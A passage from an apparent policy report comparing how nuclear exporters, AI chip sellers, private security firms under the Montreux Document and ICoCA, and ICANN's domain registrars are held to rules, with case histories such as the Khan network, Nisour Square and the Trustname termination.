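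American and British intelligence services broke up the network after infiltrating it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The officials missed a container from Turkey on the same ship, and it reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had publicly given up its weapons programme. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan. Malaysia held Tahir without trial until 2008, and a South African court gave a suspended sentence to the engineer who had brought Tradefin into the scheme.

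### Asking companies for their refusals

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control weapons-related materials and exports, whether or not it belongs to the NSG. The resolution defines "non-state actor" more narrowly than usual, as a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority. It imposes duties only on states, but calls on them to work with industry and inform companies of their obligations. Malaysia passed a general law on strategic exports in 2010.

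In 2012 Germany and the UN's disarmament office invited companies to a conference in Wiesbaden to discuss how to carry out the resolution. Later conferences, known as the Wiesbaden process, have brought exporters and officials together to compare compliance methods and raise problems with each other's paperwork. Companies that attend do not take on new duties or agree to inspections.

IAEA investigators pieced together Khan's network partly from suppliers' records, and the agency then set up a unit to study nuclear trade. Companies could voluntarily pass on suspicious enquiries, including ones they had refused, through an outreach programme and with their governments' consent. An enquiry for unusual steel proves very little by itself, but if three companies in different countries receive similar enquiries, analysts may be able to work out what somebody is trying to build. A refused enquiry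 can therefore be useful to the IAEA even if no government recorded it.

It is hard to say how many transfers such reporting has stopped. Successful refusals rarely become public, since companies protect their customers' names and governments protect their sources. The German vacuum equipment maker Leybold, whose products had reached Pakistan and Iraq, adopted a strict policy in the early 1990s and began to alert the authorities to suspicious enquiries. Its example shows that a company can change, but leaves open how often the buyers went to other suppliers.

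In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, was looking for triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These switches can be used to break up kidney stones or detonate a nuclear weapon. A salesman for the American manufacturer PerkinElmer told Karni that he would need a licence. Karni instead ordered 200 through a broker in New Jersey and named a South African hospital as the user, although a hospital needs only a handful. US agents had received an anonymous tip, and at their request PerkinElmer disabled the first batch before shipping it. The agents then followed the parts to Pakistan. PerkinElmer's help made the sting possible, but its earlier insistence on a licence had only led Karni to order through a broker.

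An employee can also get around a good compliance programme. Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the Chinese subsidiary of MKS Instruments, used other companies' names to obtain American licences for thousands of pressure transducers, then sold them to unauthorised buyers. Some of the company's transducers turned up in Iran's enrichment programme. Hu pleaded guilty in 2013. The US government did not charge the parent company, which had filed the licence paperwork.

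Exporters would like their compliance efforts to be rewarded. The World Nuclear Association's *Good Practice in Nuclear Exports* proposes "trusted" status and simpler licensing for companies with strong compliance programmes. This would leave officials more time for doubtful cases. But people who get around a company's compliance programme, as Hu did, would also gain more from doing so.

### The reactor exporters' own code

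Companies that sell whole nuclear power plants have gone further and written their own code of conduct. In October 2008 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, brought together the main reactor vendors and nuclear experts. Carnegie's *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2011) gives part of the reason: existing agreements governed states and did not explicitly apply to private companies.

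Eleven companies worked on the text for three years. The endowment and two American foundations funded the project, while the vendors paid their own expenses, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *History* (2020). A competition lawyer attended every vendors' meeting because the vendors were rivals discussing how to sell. The companies had nearly finished when the Fukushima accident of March 2011 led them to revise the text, which they announced that September.

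The first adopters were AREVA and its joint venture with Mitsubishi, ATMEA; Russia's Atomstroyexport; Canada's Candu Energy; GE Hitachi and Westinghouse in the United States; Hitachi-GE, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Toshiba in Japan; and Korea Electric Power. Babcock & Wilcox, also American, joined later. China National Nuclear Corporation and South Korea's Doosan helped draft the text but did not adopt it. The Chinese company's absence has mattered more as China has become a larger exporter.

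The *Principles of Conduct* cover safety, physical and cyber security, the environment and nuclear waste, compensation after an accident, nonproliferation, and ethics. Many of the principles concern the customer's country more than the reactor. Before signing a contract, the vendor should reasonably judge that the country has, or will have in time, a working nuclear regulator, a plan for spent fuel, and a law to compensate accident victims. The vendor also expects the country to join the main convention on nuclear safety, or to have said that it will. In effect, the companies promised to refuse some customers whom their own governments might have let them supply.

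Reactor vendors promised much less on weapons. Under the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), they export according to their national laws, design plants with IAEA safeguards in mind, and report serious proliferation concerns to their own government and, where appropriate, to the other vendors. If a customer country tests a nuclear device or leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the vendor consults its government and follows instructions. By contrast, the vendor must make its own judgment about the customer's accident compensation law. Deferring to the government on weapons is probably sensible, since a government has intelligence that a reactor company lacks, but it means the code adds least on the issue with the highest security stakes.

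The code creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Each company applies it through its own internal procedures. AREVA's purchasing department, for instance, recommended it to suppliers in a letter that accompanied AREVA's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2013). Companies agreed to train staff and make someone responsible for carrying out the code, according to Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *原子力発電所輸出者の為の行動原則（Principles of Conduct）* (2013). The vendors reviewed their own progress at meetings about twice a year, held in Moscow, Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Toronto during the first two years. Outsiders they invited, such as the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, could advise them.

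Japan's atomic energy agency thought the content of the reactor manufacturers' Principles of Conduct was not especially new but valued the companies' agreement to it, according to its *主要原子炉メーカーによる行動規範の採択*. Sources at the manufacturers called the announcement "beneficial to sales" because it would reassure countries buying their first reactor, according to Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct*.

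A code that helps sales is likely to last while sales are good, but sales were poor after Fukushima. By 2017 Westinghouse was bankrupt and AREVA was being broken up. In *Leveling Up the Nuclear Trade Playing Field*, Levite and Dalton (2017) warned of a race to the bottom as Russia and China came to dominate the market, and noted that the American industry had periodically asked for looser rules. They also wrote that Russia refused to make even existing standards a condition of supply. Russia's state-owned exporter had adopted a code under which vendors were to consider such standards before signing a contract, so adopting the code may have changed little.

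The code now seems to be largely dormant. The Carnegie Endowment suspended its project in 2016, according to its *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*. This did not formally end the code, because the vendors had taken over the day-to-day work years earlier, and in 2020 JAIF posted a renewed commitment from the three Japanese vendors. Company compliance departments still handle some of the same concerns. Westinghouse's department, for example, has programmes for trade and nuclear safeguards, according to the company's ethics code (Westinghouse, 2025). But each department answers to its own company, whereas the Principles' joint review let competitors question one another.

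### Urenco's committee of governments

Governments supervise Urenco, the company whose designs Khan stole, much more closely. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and the company was founded in 1971. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies share the rest. Managers run the business from day to day, but under the treaty a Joint Committee of officials from the three governments oversees safeguards, the protection of secret technology, and exports of that technology and enriched uranium. The committee decides unanimously, so any one government can stop a transfer.

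The three states signed the treaty and are accountable to one another under it. Urenco is not a party, but it must work within the committee's decisions. Inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority with direct powers over operators, check its plants. Later treaties with the United States and France extended similar conditions to an enrichment plant in New Mexico and a joint venture that makes centrifuges.

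Khan got his drawings anyway, through a subcontractor's office in Amsterdam. A committee that can veto sales can do little to stop an employee from copying designs, and the Dutch authorities let him leave although they suspected him. Still, no other company discussed here needs several governments to approve where its most sensitive technology goes. The governments could insist on that because they were pooling their own secrets and creating the company at the same time. Imposing the same terms on an existing company with private shareholders and its own technology would be much harder.

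### The same job for AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips used to train AI models. No equivalent of the NSG coordinates these rules. The closest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, but like the NSG it works by consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the Arrangement's control lists. Chip control therefore depends mainly on American law, which also applies to many sales made abroad.

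A chip exporter does much the same work as a nuclear exporter. It classifies the chip by computing performance, screens the buyer and applies for a licence if the rules require one. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department published warning signs for sellers, such as a data centre operator that cannot show it has enough power to run the chips ordered. The seller has little idea where a chip goes after delivery unless the chip can report its location.

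Evasion of chip export controls also resembles earlier evasion of nuclear controls. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false paperwork to hide the goods and their destination. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. It relied on the catch-all clause in the export law it passed in 2010, after the Khan affair.

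Company reporting has worked at least partly. In October 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC told the US government that a chip it had made for a customer appeared to be in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. TSMC stopped supplying the customer, and its report may have prevented further sales. But its screening had missed the order, and by the time it reported, outside analysts had found the chip by taking the processor apart and a large number of the chips had probably been delivered.

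Nvidia has much more to lose from these rules than a valve maker has from nuclear controls, because China was one of its largest markets. After the 2022 restrictions, it designed slightly weaker chips that complied with the limits, and Washington tightened the limits a year later. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly called the controls a failure. The government therefore depends for much of its screening on a company that thinks the rules are a mistake, though this doesn't mean that Nvidia ignores the law.

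The US government's own incentives have also become less clear, because it now loses revenue when it refuses a license for some chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Commerce Department set conditions for these sales in January 2026, including independent testing of the chips and security checks by the buyer.

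## How are private military firms held to the Montreux Document?

Private military and security companies hire out armed guards, military trainers and similar staff, often in countries at war. A licensing officer can stop a shipment of valves or chips before it leaves the country, but the danger with a security company is what its employees do after they arrive, in places where the local courts may barely function. After the killings at Nisour Square in Baghdad, American courts took ten years to settle whether they had the power to try the guards responsible.

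On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, opened fire on traffic in Baghdad's Nisour Square. They killed 17 Iraqi civilians, by the Iraqi government's count. Iraq could not prosecute them because in 2004 the American-led occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for acts done under their contracts.

It was unclear whether American law allowed US courts to try Blackwater's guards. A statute from 2000 let US courts try the Defense Department's contractors for serious crimes abroad. Congress extended it in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission, and Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department. Prosecutors charged five guards in December 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A year later a judge dismissed the case against the five because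 prosecutors had used statements the State Department had required the guards to give. An appeal court revived the case, and in 2014 a jury convicted four of them, one of murder and three of manslaughter. An appeal court confirmed only in 2017 that the statute covered them. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

### What governments agreed at Montreux

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, began talks about these companies in January 2006, before the Nisour Square shootings of 16 September 2007. The shootings presumably made the later meetings feel more urgent. Officials from 17 countries finished the text in the Swiss town of Montreux on 17 September 2008.

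The group included the United States and Britain, home to many of the companies, and Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of them worked. Paul Seger, head of international law at the Swiss foreign ministry, told Swissinfo that acceptance by both the hiring and the receiving countries gave the text its legitimacy. The number of participating states has since grown to 59, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, but Russia does not participate.

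Companies did not sign the Montreux Document. The organisers consulted industry representatives, but companies and campaign groups cannot join because the main aim was to remind states of their own responsibilities, according to the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009).

The Montreux Document distinguishes three kinds of state by their relationship to the company. The contracting state hires the company, and the territorial state is where it works. The home state is where the company is registered or, if it is managed mainly from another country, that country. At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state. The document defines a private military and security company by the services it provides, whatever it calls itself. These services include armed guarding, operating weapons systems, holding prisoners and training local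 forces.

Part One restates existing law in 27 paragraphs. A government may not give a company any task that the laws of war reserve for officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It must do what it can to make the companies it hires respect those laws. Employees must obey the laws of war whatever their legal status. A company director with effective control over them can be criminally liable for failing to exercise that control. Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, hiring a company does not by itself make the state responsible for what the company does.

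Part Two lists about 70 good practices. Governments that hire guards should consider a company's past conduct, its training and how it handles complaints from local people, as well as its price. Their contracts can limit the use of firearms to self-defence and the defence of others, and let officials remove a particular guard. After misconduct, governments can fine the company, end its contract or bar it from future work. Territorial and home states should name an office to license companies. When governments negotiate the legal status of contractors, they should settle questions of jurisdiction and immunity so that somebody can still hold a wrongdoer to account, a practice that closely fits the Nisour Square case.

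The Montreux Document says that it creates no new obligations and that states don't have to follow any particular good practice. The participating states appointed no inspectors. A government that ignores the document may well be violating the Geneva Conventions, but it isn't breaking a commitment made at Montreux. The document was probably most useful in correcting what the ICRC called the "prevailing misconception" that contractors work in a legal vacuum. It also gave officials who write contracts for guards a detailed list of what to ask for.

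### The code that companies signed

In November 2010, 58 companies signed the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* in Geneva. Blackwater, by then renamed Xe Services, was among them. Switzerland again convened the talks, but this time companies negotiated alongside governments and civil society groups. The signatories promised to use force only to defend themselves or others, to vet and train their staff, to report incidents, and to take no part in torture or human trafficking.

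By June 2013 the code had 659 signatories. Companies could sign with little burden because no outside body yet checked whether they complied. In September 2013 companies, governments and civil society groups launched the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to monitor compliance. Members had to pay fees and accept oversight, and most signatories did not join. ICoCA had only 113 member companies in October 2022. Some of the missing signatories had guarded ships against Somali pirates and lost their business when the piracy declined. Even so, the drop suggests that many companies were willing to sign the code but saw no reason to pay for oversight.

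Membership has recovered since then. At the end of October 2025, ICoCA had 177 member companies headquartered in 56 countries, according to its annual report (ICoCA, 2025). More of its members work in Iraq than in any other country.

ICoCA is a non-profit association under Swiss law. Its members include eight governments (Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay) and 60 civil society groups from 25 countries. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on its board. Security companies therefore have to satisfy a board on which their industry is a minority, whereas the nuclear reactor vendors reviewed only one another under their code.

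The code "binds member companies", according to the ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell*. A member that breaks its promises answers to ICoCA, which brings it close to being a direct party. But ICoCA is a private association, so the promises bind the company as a member, not as a subject of international law.

The arrangement binds governments even more loosely. The Montreux Document is not a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to support the code. By contrast, in a two-level agreement, which joins a treaty between states to a second agreement that companies sign, the treaty can oblige governments to make the second agreement work.

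### Joining and getting certified

To join, a company applies to ICoCA's staff in Geneva, who check its background before the board decides. From July to September 2025, 22 companies applied and ICoCA approved four, according to its quarterly update (ICoCA, 2025), though some applications were probably still under review. Companies hold one of three statuses.

| Status | Companies, 1 November 2025 | What it means |
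|---|---|---|
| Certified Member | 85 | Has passed an outside audit and ICoCA's own review |
| Transitional Member | 22 | Is working towards certification |
| Affiliate | 70 | Accepts the code and ICoCA's oversight without certification |

A company is certified when an accredited body finds that it meets a written standard. For guarding on land, the usual standards are ANSI/ASIS PSC.1, which an American industry body published in 2012, and ISO 18788, an international standard from 2015 with similar content. Both require a management system that includes written rules on the use of force, an assessment of the risks to local people, training and weapons records, a procedure for complaints, and a way for the company to learn from its mistakes.

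The company hires an auditing firm, which reads these documents and then visits to check whether staff follow them. Auditors normally return every year, and a certificate lasts three years. Before granting its own certification, ICoCA asks for further evidence on human rights, which the standards cover less fully than the code does.

This kind of audit can establish that a company trains its guards and keeps records of what they do. It is much weaker evidence of how the guards behave on duty, because auditors visit only a sample of sites for a few days and the company knows they are coming. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. National accreditation agencies supervise the auditing firms, which limits how lenient the firms can be but gives them little reason to be strict.

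Fewer than half of ICoCA's companies are certified, so a company described to customers only as "with ICoCA" may be an affiliate that has not passed an audit.

### Monitoring, complaints and expulsion

ICoCA also monitors companies itself, since certification is weak evidence of how they behave in the field. Companies submit assessments of their own performance, and ICoCA's staff compare these with press reports and information from civil society members, and sometimes visit the companies.

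In December 2024, reviewers from the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) visited the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, which the Canadian company Barrick operates, for what ICoCA called its first field-based review. UN human rights experts had written in April 2024 about alleged abuses at the mine, and their letter mentioned the ICoCA-certified security company that guards it. The reviewers spoke to guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and local residents. They found no credible evidence that the security company had abused anyone's rights, and sent it and Barrick a detailed report with recommendations.

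The review did not cover the Tanzanian police because ICoCA has no authority over them. The police also guard the mine, and campaigners have accused them of most of the killings there. A clean finding for the private guards therefore settles only part of the complaint, and residents who have been shot outside the mine may care little who employed the gunman. ICoCA has agreed to return to the mine.

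Visits like this are expensive for a small organisation. ICoCA spent about 2 million Swiss francs in 2024, including 1.2 million on staff, to oversee companies that operate in 106 countries and territories. It ran a deficit of 265,540 francs, which cut its reserve by more than half. Governments provided about 54 percent of its income and company fees about 39 percent. The American contribution fell from 200,762 francs in 2023 to 108,167 in 2024, and ICoCA lists only the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as its main government funders for 2025.

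People who believe a company has harmed them can complain to ICoCA. It can check whether the company's own complaints procedure is fair and can help the two sides reach a settlement, but it cannot award damages. In 2025 it received nine complaints about security companies and turned away nine more because they concerned other kinds of organisation.

Nine complaints about 177 companies is very few for an industry that puts armed people in conflict zones. The companies may be behaving well, but it seems at least as likely that most people hurt by their guards have never heard of the association in Geneva or don't expect it to help.

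ICoCA's board can suspend or expel a company that fails to cooperate or fix a problem. ICoCA reported seven active compliance concerns and no terminated memberships for 2025, but its quarterly update shows two terminations between July and September. The annual figure appears in a summary of monitoring and complaints, so it may leave out terminations for other reasons, such as unpaid fees. If so, ICoCA expelled no companies that year for breaking the code.

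### Contracts as the penalty

ICoCA cannot fine a company or stop it from trading. Expulsion hurts a company only if its customers insist on membership, as several large ones have. In 2013 the US State Department said it expected to require membership from companies bidding for its worldwide guarding contracts, and it later did. Britain's Foreign Office made membership a condition of guarding contracts in dangerous countries, and the UN adopted a similar condition for armed guards. The US Defense Department required compliance with PSC.1 or ISO 18788 in its security contracts.

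For a company that depends on embassy contracts, these procurement rules make a voluntary code almost as binding as a licence requirement. A government can also introduce them quickly, because choosing its suppliers requires no new treaty and often no new statute.

Switzerland has gone further with a law, in force since 2015, that requires companies based there to commit to the code if they sell security services abroad, whoever their customer is. The government later tightened this to require membership of ICoCA, so a Swiss company that leaves faces legal as well as commercial consequences. The law also bans these companies from taking a direct part in fighting. Other home states could likewise use national law to implement the code, which the companies helped to write.

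A private customer with a reputation to protect, such as a mining company, has some of the same reasons as a foreign ministry to choose its security firm carefully. ICoCA reported that more multinational companies were asking for its certification. Some of them attend as observers, with a working group that meets every quarter. The Austrian energy company OMV joined as an observer in 2025.

But customers may not use this power when it matters. The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract in Iraq in April 2008, seven months after Nisour Square, because it needed armed escorts for its diplomats and few other companies could supply them at that scale. It moved the work to another company only after Iraq refused Blackwater an operating licence in early 2009. The threat to stop buying is weakest against the supplier a government most depends on, and governments would face the same problem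 if they tried to discipline AI developers through their contracts.

### Whether guards behave better

The growth in members and certificates does not show that guards now harm fewer people. Companies that join often have customers who already demanded good conduct, so they might have had fewer incidents than their competitors even without the code. Comparing incidents in Iraq before and after 2010 would not help much, since American troops left in 2011 and the work changed. A fair test would need incident records for similar companies inside and outside ICoCA, and companies outside it have little reason to provide them.

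*Private Military Companies and Child Rights* (Kinsey and Has, 2026), a study for the UN children's agency, UNICEF, combines legal analysis with documented cases and interviews with UNICEF field staff. It links private military companies, directly or indirectly, to all six "grave violations" against children that the UN tracks in armed conflicts, which include killing, recruitment and attacks on schools. Kinsey and Has conclude that existing rules are inadequate to prevent, monitor or remedy the harm. Their cases include Blackwater in Iraq, which predates the code, and the Wagner Group, which never joined it, so the study is better evidence of large gaps in the rules than of the code failing where it applies.

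Outsiders also have trouble judging ICoCA's work because it publishes few detailed findings about individual companies. Its account of the North Mara review, for example, does not name the security company. Since 2019, an agreement with the Swiss government has protected the confidentiality of ICoCA's documents, and ICoCA says this strengthens its independence. Confidentiality probably makes companies more open with reviewers, and chemical plant operators asked for similar protection in international inspections. But after a chemical inspection, other governments at least learn whether issues remain unresolved, whereas a person injured by a guard may learn nothing about what ICoCA found. ICoCA has said it will publish more about its monitoring and complaints.

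Industry representatives hold two of the six seats on the ICoCA board committee that deals with compliance. Their knowledge of the business is useful, and government and civil society members can outvote them. Still, companies help decide how ICoCA treats other companies, some of which may be their competitors or partners.

ICoCA's supporters can fairly say that it was never meant to replace the criminal courts. A guard who murders someone should be prosecuted, and his employer can be sued. But ICoCA acknowledges that prosecutors have won very few cases against companies for complicity in crimes by their security providers, and that most victims get no remedy. In August 2025 it launched a project with civil society groups, partly funded by the European Union, to document abuses and bring cases in six countries, including Mozambique, Iraq and Colombia. If the project works, evidence that could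 previously lead only to a company's expulsion from ICoCA might support a prosecution or a claim for damages.

### Wagner and the customers who don't ask

The Wagner Group, a Russian company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya, Mali and the Central African Republic. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed at least 500 people in Moura, Mali, in March 2022. Western governments identified the foreigners as Wagner fighters. Russian law did not recognise private military companies, and for years Moscow denied any connection with Wagner. After Wagner's brief mutiny in June 2023, President Putin said the state had fully financed the group. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August, and the Russian defence ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

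Purchasing rules could not restrain Wagner, because its customers did not want restraint. The legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of legislators from across Europe, said that some governments use such groups to hide their part in a conflict and maintain "plausible deniability". The committee found that violations were growing while accountability was "mostly absent".

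It would be unfair to blame the code for this, because it was written for companies that sell protection to customers with something to lose, and Wagner was closer to an unacknowledged branch of the Russian armed forces. Much of Part One of the Montreux Document still applies to Russia and Mali, since it restates law that binds them whether or not they support the document. Putin's admission also strengthens the case for holding Russia responsible, although paying a force is not enough by itself to make the state legally responsible for its acts. But neither the Montreux Document nor ICoCA provides a way to enforce that law against an unwilling government.

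### The UN talks on a binding instrument

In the autumn of 2010, just before the companies signed their code, the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to consider international regulation of the industry. Its mandate included "the option of elaborating a legally binding instrument", according to the council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group*. The United States and Britain, home to much of the industry, voted against setting up the group.

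The UN Human Rights Council gave the talks a new mandate in 2017. When it renewed the mandate in 2020, it asked for the content of a framework to be worked out "without prejudging the nature thereof", as it later recalled. Governments could therefore negotiate the text without first agreeing whether it would be a treaty. This wording has kept reluctant governments in the talks, but it also means that years of drafting could produce another non-binding document.

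Governments met for a sixth session in April 2025 to discuss a revised fourth draft, which covered licensing, standards for companies' operations, complaints and public transparency. The UN Human Rights Council's report on the session includes the argument that a well-designed framework would help states supervise companies and would encourage companies to act responsibly. ICoCA (2025) backed the effort and offered to help states carry out whatever they agreed. It has an interest in a text that gives voluntary certification a role alongside state regulation, but licensing offices in poorer countries might well find its audits useful.

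Delegates at a seventh session considered a revised fifth draft in April 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told them that an effective international framework was needed, according to Isenberg's *High Commissioner Türk* (2026). The Council had renewed the mandate for the talks for three years in October 2023, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 16 Texts* (2023), so it needed another renewal in the autumn of 2026. PACE has separately called for more international regulation, including redress for victims.

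Even a binding treaty based on licensing would apply to companies only through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A government that wanted to use a company like Wagner could stay out of the treaty, as Russia stayed out of the Montreux Document. The treaty would mostly help countries that are willing to regulate but lack a model law or the political backing to pass one.

Critics of the fifth draft have focused on what it omits. Mosidze (2025) compared it with existing international law on weapons in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*. According to the Geneva Academy's *New working paper identifies regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument*, he found several shortcomings and called for stronger standards to stop these companies from contributing to the spread of arms.

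Surveillance is another gap. It was a small part of what security companies sold when the current talks began in 2017. These companies increasingly collect personal data and carry out cyber operations, according to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*. The campaign group wants the instrument to treat privacy as a safeguard in its own right. It also argues that a company providing surveillance for military or security purposes already counts as a private military and security company, even if it employs no guards.

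ICoCA faces the same question about whom its code should cover. In 2025, students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with ICoCA, recommended that the code cover drones, AI and surveillance technology. They also wanted to widen the definition of a security provider to include technology companies that test their products in war zones while giving military aid to one side. ICoCA has said it will prioritize learning how to monitor technology companies that provide security services, and it is considering a revision of the code. Its present methods suit companies with armed guards and training records. Auditors would need quite different skills to tell whether a targeting program or a camera network met the same standard.

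## How did ICANN, a private body, come to run part of the internet's security?

To sell .com addresses to the public as a registrar, a company needs a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California. Losing that contract is a greater threat to the company than expulsion from ICoCA is to a security firm. No treaty created ICANN, and no government now supervises it.

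ICANN's power comes from its place in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. When someone types example.org, their internet provider's computer queries a root server to find the servers for .org, then queries one of those to find example.org. Twelve organisations run the root servers, and all of them publish the same small file, the root zone. It lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .org or .ru) and the servers responsible for it.

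Anyone who could change the root's entry for .ru could send people trying to reach Russian websites to other servers, or keep them from connecting at all. Someone who could forge answers from the root could send a bank's customers to a fake site, and they might never notice.

### How Washington let go

In the 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept the internet's central records under US government contracts, while the company Network Solutions edited the root zone file. In January 1998 Postel emailed several root server operators and asked them to copy the file from his computer instead of the company's, and most did. He called it a test and reversed the change about a week later, after the White House objected. This showed that control of the root depended on whom a few operators chose to trust.

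That June the US Commerce Department published a plan to hand the work to a private non-profit, and ICANN's founders incorporated it in September. The department kept supervising through a series of agreements. Under the main contract, ICANN processed requests to change the root zone, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) approved each one. Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, then made the change. American officials described the department's role as clerical. But in 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay a .xxx domain for pornography after receiving thousands of letters of protest.

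The contract became harder to defend after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Critics in Congress thought that authoritarian governments would seize control anyway, and four states sued. A federal court in Texas turned the states down, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (Strickling, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*, 2016).

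An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, took over the day-to-day work, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Verisign still edits the root zone, but NTIA (2016) reported that it now does so under a contract with ICANN. ICANN, which used to be an operator under contract, now hires the operators. An outside official no longer approves each change. Legal powers over ICANN's board replaced American supervision.

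### Who can overrule the board

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight. Three "supporting organisations", which develop policy on numerical addresses, country domains such as .uk and generic domains such as .com, pick two each. A committee of ordinary internet users picks one, and the chief executive has the last seat.

Governments only advise. More than 180 of them belong to the Governmental Advisory Committee. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) give special weight to advice that the committee adopts without any formal objection, and set the following thresholds:

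| Decision | Who takes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject governments' consensus advice | The board | 60 percent of directors |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | The Empowered Community | Three of its five bodies in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee picked | The Empowered Community | Three of five in favour, no more than one against |
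| Recall the whole board except the chief executive | The Empowered Community | Four of five in favour, no more than one against |

With all sixteen seats filled, an ordinary majority is nine votes and 60 percent is ten, so the higher threshold requires one more vote. The duties that come with a rejection probably matter more. The board has to give its reasons and try in good faith to find a solution that both sides accept. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* argues that this burden can influence the board before it votes.

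The Empowered Community consists of the three supporting organisations, the users' committee and the Governmental Advisory Committee. Since October 2016 it has formally appointed every director except the chief executive, and it can also reject budgets, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*. The community is a legal body under Californian law and can go to court there if the board ignores it. Getting the five to act together is difficult. In June 2026 an attempt to reject a bylaw change lapsed because no second body supported the petition, as the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) recorded. The community does not appear to have ever recalled a board, so any influence that power has comes from the threat of its use.

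A company or person harmed when ICANN breaks its own bylaws can also ask a panel of outside arbitrators to review the decision. Amazon did this after Brazil and Peru objected to its application for .amazon. The Governmental Advisory Committee reached a consensus against the application in 2013, and the board rejected it the following year. In 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the board should have judged the merits of the objection for itself. Amazon got its domain in 2020.

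### How one registrar lost its accreditation

Registries are companies that run a whole top-level domain, and registrars sell individual names to the public. ICANN binds both through contracts rather than treaties. Its standard *Registry Agreement* (2026) is between ICANN, a Californian non-profit, and the registry company, and no state is a party. Most operators of country domains have no comparable contract with ICANN, so these rules do not apply to names under .ru or .de.

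For years, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse, but their contracts did not clearly require them to stop it. Registries and registrars voted in 2023 to add that requirement, and ICANN began enforcing it on 5 April 2024. It covers malware, phishing, networks of hijacked computers, secret redirection to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these (ICANN, 2024). It does not cover disinformation or most other objectionable content.

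Trustname, an Estonian registrar, advertised itself as "bulletproof". In February 2026, under pressure from ICANN, it introduced a plan to handle abuse reports properly, but new complaints still arrived. On 10 June, after weeks of emails and unanswered phone calls, ICANN declared Trustname in breach and gave it 21 days to comply.

That first notice, ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), describes how the registrar Trustname closed some reports because the sender used a free email service. In one case, Trustname had already confirmed that a domain existed only to spread malware. It still gave the customer time to move the malware elsewhere, telling him that a suspension might come within three business days and that he should be "fully ready for domain migration".

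On 26 June, ICANN sent the registrar Trustname a second *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), about websites impersonating banks and a government tax agency. Trustname had received what appeared to be sufficient evidence, but it suspended the domains only several weeks later, after ICANN contacted it. Trustname admitted that it had not acted promptly. According to Domain Incite, a third notice, on 16 July, concerned a domain used to steal payment card details.

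ICANN issued a fourth notice on 26 August and ended Trustname's accreditation the next day because the registrar had missed a deadline to fix its breaches and had committed at least three serious ones within twelve months. ICANN's own monitoring also showed that, while Trustname was supposedly improving, the median share of its domains reported for phishing had risen from about 0.7 percent in January to about 10 percent in August, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*.

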